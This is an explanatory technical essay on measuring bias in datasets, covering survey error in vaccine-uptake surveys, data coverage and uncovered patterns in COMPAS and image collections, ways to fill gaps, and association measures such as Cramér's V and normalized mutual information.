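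An equation from Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, explains how so much data can be so wrong:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the population average. The fraction of the population in the sample is f, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ on the trait being studied. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the trait. The equation is exact. For example, if two people in a population of four have had the vaccine and the sample consists of those two, then ρ is 1, f is 0.5 and σ is 0.5. The equation gives an error of 1 × 1 × 0.5, or 50 percentage points, which matches the difference between the sample average of 100 percent and the population average of 50 percent.

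Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues applied the equation to the two surveys in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. In the Delphi-Facebook case, 53 percent of adults were vaccinated, so σ is √(0.53 × 0.47), or about 0.5. The country has roughly 255 million adults, so f is about 0.001 and the middle factor is about 32. An error of 0.17 then requires a ρ of 0.17 / (32 × 0.5), or about 0.01. In most research a correlation that small would not be worth mentioning, but here it means that a simple random sample of nine people would on average have been about as accurate as the 250,000 responses (0.5² / 0.17² ≈ 9). Someone who treated those responses as a random sample would have calculated a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

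More data from the same source wouldn't have reduced the error. If Facebook had recruited four times as many people who responded in the same way, 70 percent of them would still have reported a vaccination. The middle factor in the equation would have halved, but ρ would have doubled.

India's version of the survey was even less accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that estimates from its 25,000 weekly responses were off by 37 percentage points on average, making them only as accurate as estimates from a random sample of two people.

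A representativeness score could have given only limited warning. In the US survey, 21 percent of respondents had less than a college education after weighting, compared with 39 percent of adults. That is a distance of 0.18 and a score of 0.82, which is "excellent" on Hadfield and Konya's scale. A smaller telephone survey in India, run by the polling organization CVoter, closely matched the census after weighting. Its respondents were 52 percent men, 70 percent lived in rural areas and 87 percent had less than a college education, compared with census figures of 52, 69 and 87 percent. Yang and colleagues still found an average error of 14 points. Bradley and colleagues showed that the Household Pulse survey also matched the US population on education and race after weighting. The people who answer a survey can differ from others of the same age, sex and education, and a comparison of group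 shares can't detect this. The same could happen with medical records that match a country's age and sex distribution but come only from people who could afford the clinic.

A tool that inspects a dataset can't calculate ρ either, because that takes information about everyone outside the dataset. Researchers could calculate it for the vaccination surveys only because the government had counted the doses.

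The designers of the Delphi-Facebook survey disputed this assessment of their data. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) say they built the survey to detect local changes quickly, and that a constant bias cancels out when one week's estimate is subtracted from another's. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate was close to the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.8. In the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well. They also point out that Meng's equation attributes all the error to who is in the sample, although some people may have answered incorrectly.

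It is a good reply, and Yang and colleagues partly support it. They found that the effective sample size rose when they used the same data to estimate changes over time or differences between men and women. But the bias wasn't constant, and Bradley and colleagues noted that both big US surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising. The survey was fit for ranking states but not for estimating the national rate, even though its group shares were the same in both uses.

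### Choosing the reference population

The reference population depends on where people will use the model, and the dataset doesn't record that. In the Indian survey, for example, 84 percent of respondents were men before weighting. The distance is only 0.08 if the reference population is Facebook's active users in India, 76 percent of whom were men, but 0.32 if it is all Indian adults, 52 percent of whom were men. On this measure, a developer of a Facebook feature could accept the data, but a health ministry could not.

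The mismatch may be harder to see in found data. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, give the example of a survey of teenage drug use that reaches only high school students. The survey may match the school population perfectly but leave out dropouts and home-schooled teenagers, whose drug use may well be different. They add that the population can change after the data is collected.

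The choice can involve values as well as facts. Hadfield and Konya count every person in the world equally by default, and acknowledge that this is a normative position. They suggest that a survey on adapting to climate change might reasonably give more weight to the countries most at risk, and their software accepts custom benchmarks. A benchmark's accuracy also depends on its source. Their data on religion dates from 2010 and may overstate the number of believers in countries that have since become more secular.

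### When nobody recorded the groups

Calculating each group's share of the dataset requires knowing which group each record belongs to. Tables often include sex or age, but collections of photographs usually don't. Most of the 20 datasets of facial expressions that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined had little or no such information, so the researchers used FairFace, a model that predicts race, sex and age from a face.

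Paid workers can also check whether a dataset includes enough members of a group. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) used workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, to check whether a set of 1,522 portraits included at least 50 women. Their method shows a worker a batch of up to 50 pictures and asks whether any of them shows a woman. It discards the batch if the answer is no, and otherwise splits it in half and asks again. This took between 71 and 75 tasks, compared with between 284 and 386 when workers were asked about one picture at a time. Three workers did each task and the majority answer counted. Of the individual answers, 1.36 percent were wrong.

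This method is cheap and accurate, but it can only establish that a group reaches a minimum count, not what the group's share is. It stops as soon as it has found 50 women, although the portraits actually included 215. To calculate total variation distance, it would be better to have people label a random selection of pictures one at a time. With 400 pictures, the estimate of any group's share would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure.

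Software is cheaper still, but its errors can be large. Mousavi and colleagues ran DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis program, on several sets of photographs with known answers. One set had 20 women among 3,000 people. The program classified 96.5 percent of the people correctly, but only 8 percent of those it labeled as women were women. These figures imply that it labeled 100 people as women, of whom 92 were men, and missed 12 of the 20 women. Its labels would put the share of women at 3.3 percent, when the true share is 0.7 percent, so the set would pass a check for at least 50 women.

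In another set, with 403 women among 994 people, the program made the opposite mistake. Almost everyone it labeled as a woman was one, but it found only about half of the women. It estimated their share at 20 percent, when the true share was 41 percent. If the reference population is half women, the dataset's true distance from that population is 0.09, but the tool would report 0.30.

Both results follow from one equation:

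estimated share = (fraction of women found) × (true share) + (fraction of men mislabeled) × (1 − true share)

When women are rare, men mislabeled as women distort the count more than the women the program misses, because even a small fraction of many men is a large number. When women are common, the missed women matter more. An analyst who knew what fraction of the men and of the women the program mislabels could calculate the true share of women. But these fractions vary between datasets (the program mislabeled 3 percent of the men in the first set and 0.2 percent in the second), so someone has to measure them by hand-labeling part of each dataset. Mousavi and colleagues also tried having workers check the program's labels. With one version of DeepFace, this reduced the number of tasks for the 994 portraits from 80 to 14, but on a set with 200 women among 3,000 people it increased the number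 from 51 to 97.

All these methods require somebody to decide which groups to look for. *GELDA* (Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan, 2023) uses a language model to make that choice. The user describes the collection in a few words, such as "a photo of a bird". The language model, GPT-3.5 in the paper's tests, generates ten categories, such as habitat and plumage, and five possible values for each. It also labels each category as concerning either objects or the whole image. A vision-language model, which connects pictures with text, then detects the objects, and another selects the description that best fits the whole image.

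GELDA found regularities that the datasets' own labels don't cover. It labeled more than 60 percent of the cars in one collection as brand new, and more than a third of the birds in another as perching on a branch. Some of its suggestions were useless, such as "circle" as the shape of a bird. The image labels were only moderately reliable. Kabra and colleagues measured the chance that an image with an attribute gets a higher score for it than an image without. The averages ranged from 65 to 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guesses. People mostly agreed with the labels for backgrounds, but less often with those for styles of clothing or color schemes. Kabra and colleagues warn that wrong labels skew the analysis and that the harm may be greatest with faces, so they advise users to inspect the labeled images themselves. The warning still applies, though current models would presumably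 do better.

GELDA's percentages also lack a reference population. Kabra and colleagues suggest that a value found in more than 30 percent of images may be cause for concern. In a category with five values, an even split would give each 20 percent, so this threshold tests whether the values are evenly distributed. To test representativeness, a user would need to know how often birds perch on branches in the images the model will process, and no such count exists.

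## Whether every group has enough examples

A dataset can match its reference population exactly and still contain too few examples of a small group. If a group makes up 0.2 percent of the population, a proportional dataset of 10,000 records has only 20 of its members. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 60, about 5 percent of whom might be pregnant. A perfect sample of 1,000 people would include 50 pregnant people, very few of them over 40. More careful sampling wouldn't help, because the proportions are already correct.

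Coverage is a different requirement: each group, or combination of attributes, must have at least a set minimum number of records, whatever its share of the population. If the minimum is 30, the group that makes up 0.2 percent falls short in a dataset of 10,000 records and passes in one of 15,000. Coverage also differs from evenness. In a dataset of a million records, the same group would have 2,000, which is plenty, but the groups would be as uneven as before.

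Too few examples of a group can cause errors that are easy to recognize afterward. A Nikon camera that warned photographers when somebody had blinked classified many East Asian people's open eyes as closed, which Asudeh and colleagues attribute to a lack of East Asian faces in the training data. When race is the only attribute that matters, a developer can prevent this by counting the examples in a handful of groups. It's much harder to check every combination of race, sex, age and other attributes.

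### Finding the gaps in a small table

Asudeh and colleagues describe each group by a pattern, which specifies values for some attributes and leaves the others open. For example, "Hispanic women" specifies race and sex but leaves age and marital status open. A pattern is uncovered if it matches fewer records than a threshold the user sets.

If a pattern is uncovered, so is every more specific version of it. For example, a dataset with five Hispanic women can't have ten married Hispanic women. Listing all the uncovered patterns would therefore repeat the same gap many times. A maximal uncovered pattern (MUP) is an uncovered pattern whose more general versions are all covered, so listing only the MUPs describes each gap as broadly as possible.

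Here is an invented dataset of ten people with three attributes, each of which has two values. The threshold is 2.

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Men 40 and over | 1 | 2 |
| Women under 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Women 40 and over | 0 | 0 |

All six patterns that specify one attribute are covered, because there are six men, four women, seven people under 40, three people aged 40 and over, five people in the city and five in the countryside.

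Two of the twelve patterns that specify two attributes are uncovered. The dataset has no women aged 40 or over, and only one city dweller in that age group. Both patterns are MUPs, because women, people aged 40 or over, and city dwellers are all covered.

The patterns that specify all three attributes are the eight cells of the table. Four cells have fewer than two people, but three of these lie inside the MUPs already found. The fourth, men under 40 in the countryside, has one person. The data has three men under 40, three men in the countryside and three people under 40 in the countryside, so each broader group has enough people and this pattern is the third MUP. The three MUPs summarize six uncovered patterns.

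### Searching without counting every combination

A pattern can either fix an attribute at one of its values or leave it open, so the number of patterns is found by adding one to each attribute's number of values and multiplying the results. The small table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. The four attributes that Asudeh and colleagues used from the COMPAS data give 600. A collection of Airbnb listings with 36 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether there is a washer, has about 150 quadrillion. In their tests, a program that counted every pattern never finished within the time limit.

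They wrote three faster algorithms, all of which rely on the fact that making a pattern more specific can never increase its count.

Pattern-Breaker starts with the most general pattern, which matches everyone. It then counts the people who match each pattern that specifies one attribute, then two, and so on, skipping any pattern more specific than one already found to be uncovered. In the small table, this avoids only three of the 27 counts. If the table had no women, counting them once would let the tool skip eight more specific patterns.

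Pattern-Combiner counts the most specific patterns in one pass through the data, then adds those counts to get the counts for more general patterns. For example, if the data contains two rural women under 40 and none aged 40 or over, it contains two rural women in total. The algorithm stops generalizing a pattern once it is covered, because every more general version must be covered too.

DeepDiver follows one path down until it finds an uncovered pattern, then climbs to the broadest uncovered version. In the small table, it might start with everyone, then narrow to people of 40 and over (three), men of 40 and over (three), and men of 40 and over in the city (one). This last pattern is uncovered, but so is the more general pattern of people of 40 and over in the city. Every pattern above that one is covered, so it is a MUP. DeepDiver can then skip everything more general or more specific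 than the MUP and search elsewhere.

Pattern-Breaker works best when the gaps are broad, and Pattern-Combiner when they are narrow. On a million Airbnb listings, DeepDiver was at least as fast as both at every threshold. All three took less than two minutes with 17 attributes. When DeepDiver looked only for gaps involving one or two attributes, it took about ten seconds with 35 attributes. The number of records had little effect on running time. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage in Databases with Multiple Relations* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to data spread over several linked tables, such as one for road accidents and another for the vehicles involved.

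No algorithm can be fast in every case, because the list of MUPs can itself be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with an artificial dataset of n records and n yes-or-no attributes, where n is even. Each record has a "yes" for one attribute, a different one each time, and the threshold is n/2 + 1. With n = 4, the threshold is 3:

- A pattern that requires one "yes" matches one record. There are four such patterns, and all are MUPs.
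- A pattern that requires one "no" matches three records and is covered.
- A pattern that requires two "no"s matches two records. There are six ways to choose two attributes out of four, so this adds six MUPs.

The total is ten. In general it is n + C(n, n/2), where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the attributes. The paper mistakenly states that this total is greater than 2ⁿ, which is 16 for n = 4. The two are equal when n = 2, and the total is smaller for every larger n. The conclusion still holds, because adding two attributes multiplies C(n, n/2) by nearly four. With n = 40, 40 records have about 138 billion MUPs.

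Real data is less extreme, but the list can still be too long to read. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50 had several thousand MUPs. Most specified five or six attributes, fewer than 40 specified two, and only one specified a single attribute. Asudeh and colleagues recommend focusing on the broad gaps, which specify few attributes, because a dataset that lacks black men is usually a bigger problem than one that lacks single black men over 60.

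### The gaps in the COMPAS data

Asudeh and colleagues searched the COMPAS data for groups with fewer than 10 records, defining groups by sex, age band, race and marital status. Each value had at least 10 records, so checking one attribute at a time would have found no gaps. Checking combinations of values revealed 65 maximal uncovered patterns (MUPs), of which 19 specified two attributes, 23 specified three and 23 specified all four.

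One of the 19 describes the two widowed Hispanic people in the dataset, both of whom had offended several times. A model could generalize from these two and wrongly predict that every widowed Hispanic person will offend again, or it could ignore them and apply patterns from everyone else, which may not fit this group.

To measure the effect of a gap, the researchers chose Hispanic women, a group large enough to test, with 100 members in the data. They set aside 20 of these women at random for testing. They then trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, on everyone in the data who was not a Hispanic woman, plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women.

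With no Hispanic women in the training data, the model's accuracy for the 20 test cases was below 50 percent. It improved as the researchers added Hispanic women, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76 percent. Hispanic women make up only 1.5 percent of the 6,889 people, so even a 30-point improvement for them would raise the overall figure by less than half a point. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

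Twenty people are very few, however. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the usual formula for the uncertainty of an accuracy measured on a small group:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of people tested)

For an accuracy of 50 percent and 20 people, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. That range excludes the 76 percent accuracy for people in general, so the model probably was worse for Hispanic women. But each test case changes the measured accuracy by five percentage points, so one or two people could account for the apparent slowdown at 40. Halving the standard error would take 80 test cases, which would leave only 20 Hispanic women for training.

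Another weakness is that the label comes from prior offenses, so the model predicted whether people already had a record, not whether the police would arrest them again. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can fail on a group missing from its training data, but it doesn't measure how often a real risk score would be wrong about Hispanic women's future arrests.

It also concerns a gap that the researchers created. Hispanic women have 100 records, well above the threshold of 10. The groups that the search flagged have fewer than 10 members each, too few to test in this way.

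### A missing group matters most when it differs from the rest

Asudeh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other groups. A model trained without any women of "other races" was 39 percent accurate for them, and one trained without any men of "other races" was 59 percent accurate for those men. The researchers attribute the difference to the men's records being more like the rest of the data. This makes sense, because the accuracy of a model trained without a group depends on how well the rules it learned from other groups fit that one. But the two percentages are weak evidence by themselves. If each test involved about 20 people, the gap of 20 points has a standard error of about 15 points.

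In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) trained models to tell whether a point in a picture belonged to a cat or to the background. From about 11,000 training points, they removed all those in a patch around one ear. The best model, a decision tree, joined the cat's outline across the patch and cut off the ear. It misclassified 54 percent of the cat points in the patch as background, compared with less than 5 percent in the picture as a whole. When they restored the points, the error in the patch fell below 2 percent. They note that if the patch had been in the middle of the cat's body, the model might have done well without any points there.

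A formula from Rolf and colleagues (2021), which *When does Subgroup Balance Matter* (2025) tested on newer models, separates the value of a group's own records from the value of everyone else's:

loss for a group = a × m^(−p) + b × n^(−q) + δ

Loss measures prediction error, m is the number of records from the group, and n is the total number of records. The constants a, b, p, q and δ differ between groups, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. If p is 0.5, increasing m from 20 to 80 halves the first term. This reduces the loss substantially if a is large, but hardly at all if a is close to zero.

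In the newer experiments, giving some groups a larger share of the data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) did not improve performance for those groups. One example was patients grouped by sex in the hospital dataset MIMIC. A count of records can't distinguish these groups from ones that badly need more data, so a MUP is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the model will fail.

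### Collecting records to fill the gaps

Once a user knows the gaps, the next problem is to fill them with as few new records as possible. One record can count toward several patterns. In the ten-person table, a woman aged 40 or over who lives in the city matches both MUPs that specify two attributes.

Finding the smallest set of new records is NP-hard, so Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method. At each step it picks the combination of values that matches the most unmatched patterns, until every pattern is matched. The resulting set may be larger than the smallest possible one, but by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

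In the small table, the method would pick a woman of 40 or over in the city and stop. This identifies a useful kind of person to add, but not how many are needed. The table would then have only one woman of 40 or over, still below the threshold of 2. *Chameleon* (Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh, 2024) gives each MUP a gap, which is the threshold minus the current count, and adds records until every gap is closed. The gap is 2 for women of 40 and over and 1 for people of 40 and over in the city. Adding two women of 40 or over, one in the city and another living anywhere, closes both gaps.

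Filling the narrower gaps takes more records. The user would need six new ones to have two people in every cell of the original table, because each person belongs to only one cell.

Someone who knows the subject also has to rule out combinations that don't exist, such as pregnant men. For the COMPAS data, Asudeh and colleagues excluded people whose marital status was unknown and people under 20 who were not single. To cover every remaining pair of values, the greedy method selected five kinds of records to collect, including widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40 and people over 60 with a "significant other".

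This advice is hard to follow because the dataset consists of people whom one county arrested and scored, and nobody can collect more of them on demand. Copying the records of the two widowed Hispanic people five times each would meet the threshold of 10 but give the model no new information. The realistic options are to find records elsewhere or to generate artificial ones.

#### Records from elsewhere

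In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive-care data from 12 American hospitals to test the effect of adding records from one hospital to another's training data. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data and measured how the model's accuracy changed for each ethnic group.

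The results varied by hospital and patient group. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for white and black patients, but reduced it for patients in the "other" category. At another, accuracy rose overall and for white patients, but sometimes fell sharply for black patients and those in the "other" category. This happened even when the additional patients came from the same hospital.

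Tan and colleagues then looked for a rule that would identify helpful data. They found no statistically significant link between an increase in a group's share of the training data and accuracy for that group. Adding only one group's records didn't reliably help that group, however many were added. Choosing hospitals whose patients resembled those at the test hospital didn't help either. Some of this may be noise, since a group that makes up 5 percent of 400 test patients has 20 members, as few as in the test on Hispanic women. But large, consistent benefits from extra records should have been visible across 12 hospitals.

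One measure did track accuracy closely:

mean discrepancy = |share of a group predicted to have the outcome − share that has it|

If 30 percent of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 10 percent, the discrepancy is 0.2, and at least 20 percent of the predictions for that group must be wrong. New records can increase the discrepancy if the outcome is rarer or more common at the hospital they come from. The best results came from combining new data with calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities so that, for example, about 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent have the outcome.

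The records of Hispanic women that Asudeh and colleagues added to the training data came from the same county and file as those in the test data. This is the most favorable case, so the result probably overstates what a developer would gain by adding records from another source.

#### Artificial records

Chameleon generates pictures of people from uncovered groups. It gives an image generator, DALL·E 2 by default, a description of the person and an existing picture to alter. Chameleon rejects a new picture if its content is unlike the rest of the dataset, or if human reviewers call it unrealistic significantly more often than they do real pictures. Erfanian and colleagues report that a model trained on the enlarged dataset had much smaller gaps in performance for the uncovered groups. These checks rely on whether a picture looks plausible, and records in a table can't be judged by eye in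 the same way. An invented record of a widowed Hispanic defendant would also need a label, and two real cases are too few to choose one reliably.

### Coverage for continuous values and images

The methods described so far need categories, so someone has to divide attributes like age into bands. In the ten-person table, people aged 39 and 41 are in different groups, while people aged 41 and 80 are in the same one. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues avoid bands by measuring distance. They rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and treat each possible combination of values as a point. A point is covered if at least k records lie within distance ρ of it.

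Dividing numeric attributes into bands can hide many of the gaps in a dataset's coverage. In a test on 900 records of the latitude, longitude and altitude of Danish roads, with each attribute divided into bands, DeepDiver misclassified more than 58 percent of the uncovered points as covered at every band width tried.

They suggest about 30 for k and offer two ways to set the radius. The absolute rule uses the radius within which c × k records would lie if the data were spread evenly:

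ρ = (1/√π) × (c × k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / n)^(1/d)

Here n is the number of records, d is the number of attributes, and c is a small margin such as 2. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(2) = 1. With 10,000 records, two attributes, k = 30 and c = 2, the radius is 0.044. A circle of that size would contain 60 records if they were evenly spread, and the rule requires at least 30. Under the relative rule, the user chooses what share of the space should count as uncovered, such as 10 percent, and the software finds the radius that gives this result.

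Much of the space can be uncovered even when few people are affected. In a dataset of about 458,000 American flights, more than 98 percent of the possible combinations were uncovered, because nearly all the flights had similar values. Yet all 200 flights that the researchers drew at random as test cases were covered. The measure is more useful for individual cases. If a new person falls in an uncovered region, the software can warn the user that the model's prediction may be unreliable.

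DataEval, the software library for checking image datasets, applies the same idea to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces to represent an image, and similar images have embeddings that are close together. DataEval's "naive" rule uses the formula above with c = 2 and flags any image that has fewer than k other images within the radius.

The formula is hard to use on embeddings because they are much longer than two numbers. With 10,000 images, k = 30 and 100 numbers per image, the radius is about 2.4. If the images were spread evenly, the typical distance between two of them would be about 4.1, and almost none would have a neighbor within the radius, because most of a sphere that size lies outside the range of possible values. Real embeddings tend to bunch together, so the rule may flag few of them, but the result then depends more on how tightly the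 network packs the images than on any gap in the data.

DataEval's "adaptive" rule does not use the formula. It measures the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbor and flags the images with the largest distances, up to a percentage the user chooses. An older version of DataEval used k = 20 and 1 percent by default, settings that flag 100 images as uncovered in any dataset of 10,000, regardless of its quality. The rule is good for finding the most isolated images, but the number of flagged images does not show how well the dataset covers anything.

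Both rules also examine only the images in the dataset, so they can't detect that a collection has no pictures taken at night. DataEval has a separate score for such gaps, completeness, which measures what fraction of the embedding's dimensions the images use. It is the effective number of dimensions divided by the total. The effective number comes from the same exponential-of-entropy formula used to count effective groups. If the images vary equally along two of an embedding's four dimensions and not at all along the others, completeness is 0.5. DataEval's example is a set of vehicle pictures from cities, suburbs and countryside, all taken in daylight. Each setting may be well covered, but completeness would be low. A low score doesn't identify darkness as the missing condition, so someone has to work that out.

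All these results depend on the network that produced the embeddings. DataEval warns that a network unsuited to the subject will produce scores that reflect the network's weaknesses, and that networks can absorb social biases in training. Suppose a network was trained on few dark-skinned faces and places them all close together. Each face will have many near neighbors, so the software will class the group as well covered, even if the dataset contains little of the group's real variety.

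### Who sets the threshold and chooses the attributes

The user sets the threshold, usually with little guidance. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from a 1976 textbook on survey sampling, which calls for 20 to 50 records for each minor subgroup, and DataEval repeats it. The rule comes from surveys, which aim to estimate quantities such as averages, so it may not suit training a model. The COMPAS search used a threshold of only 10.

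A better way to set the threshold for a group's size is to start from the precision the task requires. If about 20 percent of a group have some disease, a sample of 30 people gives an estimate with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 246 people. A model may need fewer records because it can also learn from other groups, but the calculation at least ties the threshold to the size of the error. Lin and colleagues also state that the right threshold depends on what people will do with the data.

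Medical statisticians have methods for calculating how many patients a prediction model needs, but a sample large enough for the whole population may include too few patients from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example about acute kidney injury in which the recommended minimum was 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white patients, 40 black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian. If the threshold were 30 patients per group, the Hispanic and Asian groups would be too small, and if it were 50, the black group would be too small as well.

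The choice of attributes matters at least as much. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a plausible European list with three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. These combine to make 2,592 groups, even without age. A dataset with 30 records for each group would need at least 77,760 people, and more if they were spread unevenly across the groups.

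Merging categories makes the task easier but can hide the people who most need attention. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) criticizes the category "Asian" in heart-scan data as too broad, because South Asians have a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. A dataset could have thousands of Asian patients but almost no South Asians. The paper also recommends actively recruiting patients from rare groups such as Pacific Islanders, since random sampling would add very few. The COMPAS search treated "other races" as a single category, so it could not have revealed a shortage of Native Americans.

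As with representativeness scores, leaving out detail can make a dataset look better. Without marital status, the COMPAS search would not report the gap for widowed Hispanic people, although the data would be the same. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should never improve merely because someone discards information about groups, and a count of MUPs fails that test. (When nobody recorded the relevant attribute, a method from Dehghankar and Asudeh (2024), in *Mining the Minoria*, can search for sparse regions of the data where a model does badly, and a person then judges whether they correspond to a real group.)

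The search ignores labels, so even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the number of records. A dataset with records for 30 Hispanic women meets a threshold of 30 even if all of them are labeled "new arrest", and a model trained on it could learn to predict a new arrest for every Hispanic woman.

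## Bias as an association between groups and labels

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use the term "stereotypical bias" for an association between group and label. In a collection of faces sorted by emotion, for example, women may make up a larger share of the happy faces than of the whole collection. If every Hispanic woman in a dataset has the label "new arrest", a tool can detect the pattern only by comparing the labels of different groups. Representational bias is the unequal presence of groups in the dataset as a whole, regardless of their labels.

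Bias has two other common meanings. In statistics, it is a systematic error, like the excess of vaccinated people in the Delphi-Facebook survey. In everyday speech, it usually means injustice. A company's salary records could have all four kinds. If 90 percent of the employees are men, the records have representational bias. If a larger share of the men than of the women have the label "highly paid", the records have stereotypical bias. If the payroll office left out some of the women's bonuses, the records contain a systematic error. If the company pays women less than men for the same work, that is an injustice, and even accurate records will reproduce it.

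Tools tend to conflate these meanings of bias. DataEval's documentation defines bias as a systematic property of how people collected or labeled the data that makes it diverge from real conditions, which is statistical error. But the software's "Balance" score for detecting bias measures association, so it can be high for data that matches reality exactly.

### One table, three scores

Here is an invented dataset of 200 people.

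| | Positive label | Negative label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Men | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simplest measure is the difference in positive-label rates, which is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points. It is easy to understand, but it compares only two groups on one label. With seven racial groups and seven facial expressions, there would be 147 such differences.

Cramér's V summarizes a table of any size in one number. It compares the actual counts with those expected if sex and label were unrelated. Since 90 of the 200 people have a positive label, the expected counts are 45 positive and 55 negative for each sex. Each actual count differs from its expected count by 15.

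χ² = sum of (actual − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. In the example, χ² = 225/45 + 225/45 + 225/55 + 225/55 = 18.18, and V = √(18.18/200) = 0.30. A V of 0 means no association, and 1 means the strongest possible.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a person's sex helps in guessing their label. It uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that evenness scores also use. The entropy of the label is 0.688 for everyone, 0.611 among the women and 0.673 among the men. The average for the two sexes is 0.642, so knowing a person's sex removes 0.046 of the uncertainty. DataEval divides this by the entropy of the label or of sex, whichever is smaller, which gives 0.067. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use the same name for a formula that divides by the entropy of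 the two columns combined, which gives 0.035.

The same 30 points can therefore appear as 0.30, 0.067 or 0.035. The choice of measure hardly matters for comparing datasets, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether an association is large. When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied six measures of this kind to 20 collections of faces, every pair of measures ranked the collections in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.91. They recommend V partly because it has conventional cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for weak, medium and strong associations when one of the two columns has only two values.

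DataEval has an experimental check called Parity that uses V with a default threshold of 0.3. The example would just exceed it, but Parity first corrects for small samples. Even unrelated columns show some association by luck, and the correction removes the amount expected. For a table with two rows and two columns, it is

corrected V = √((χ²/n − 1/(n − 1)) / (1 − 1/(n − 1)))

This gives 0.294, so DataEval does not flag the table, although men get the positive label twice as often as women. With ten times as many people and the same percentages, the corrected V would be 0.301 and DataEval would flag the table. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues leave out such corrections because these can hide bias in small datasets.

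V also depends on how large the groups are and how common the label is. If the dataset had 1,000 men and 20 women, and the same 60 and 30 percent of them had the positive label, V would be 0.08. If 4 percent of 1,000 men and 1 percent of 1,000 women had the positive label, V would be 0.10, even though men would have it four times as often. A fixed threshold for V is therefore least likely to detect a disparity when a group is small or a label is rare.

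COMPAS would also pass. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which 61 percent of white defendants and 48 percent of black defendants had no new arrest. The gap is 13 points and V is about 0.13, less than half DataEval's threshold. Anyone using V should therefore also look at the rates and the group sizes.

### Associations in photographs

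A single score for a whole dataset doesn't identify which groups and labels are associated. DataEval gives the example of a rare class of objects photographed only at dawn. The time of day might have little association with the labels overall, but a model could use it to recognize that class.

Local measures score one combination of group and label at a time. The simplest divides the actual count by the expected count, which gives 30/45, or 0.67, for women with a positive label in the example. More complex measures range from −1 to 1 and can disagree sharply. In one collection of faces, nobody over 70 has the label "disgust" and very few have the label "fear". Normalized pointwise mutual information is −1 for disgust but only −0.22 for fear, while Ducher's Z, a measure from biology, is −1 for disgust and −0.9 for fear. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues prefer Z because its scores reflect how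 similar the two shortages are.

Image datasets rarely have annotations for every attribute that might matter, so tools that assess them have to derive some. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that combines a dataset's own annotations with the output of trained networks, such as a scene classifier. Its three groups of analyses cover objects, people and geography.

REVISE's object analyses measure how often objects appear, how large they are and what surrounds them. To compare sizes, REVISE divides all the objects in a dataset into five size classes with the same number of objects in each. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, 77 percent of the airplanes fall into the largest class, compared with 20 percent of all objects, because few of the pictures show planes far away in the sky. People appear in 43 percent of the images with food, but in 15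 percent of those with broccoli and 56 percent of those with hot dogs.

The analyses of people compare how a dataset portrays different groups. In COCO, men take up 27 percent of the image on average and women 14 percent, and men are closer to the center. People with darker skin tend to appear smaller and farther from the center than people with lighter skin. Counting objects can miss such differences. In OpenImages, another collection, men and women appear with organs (the instrument) about equally often, but the men are closer to the organ. Wang and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the men tended to be playing it, while the women were often only in the same room.

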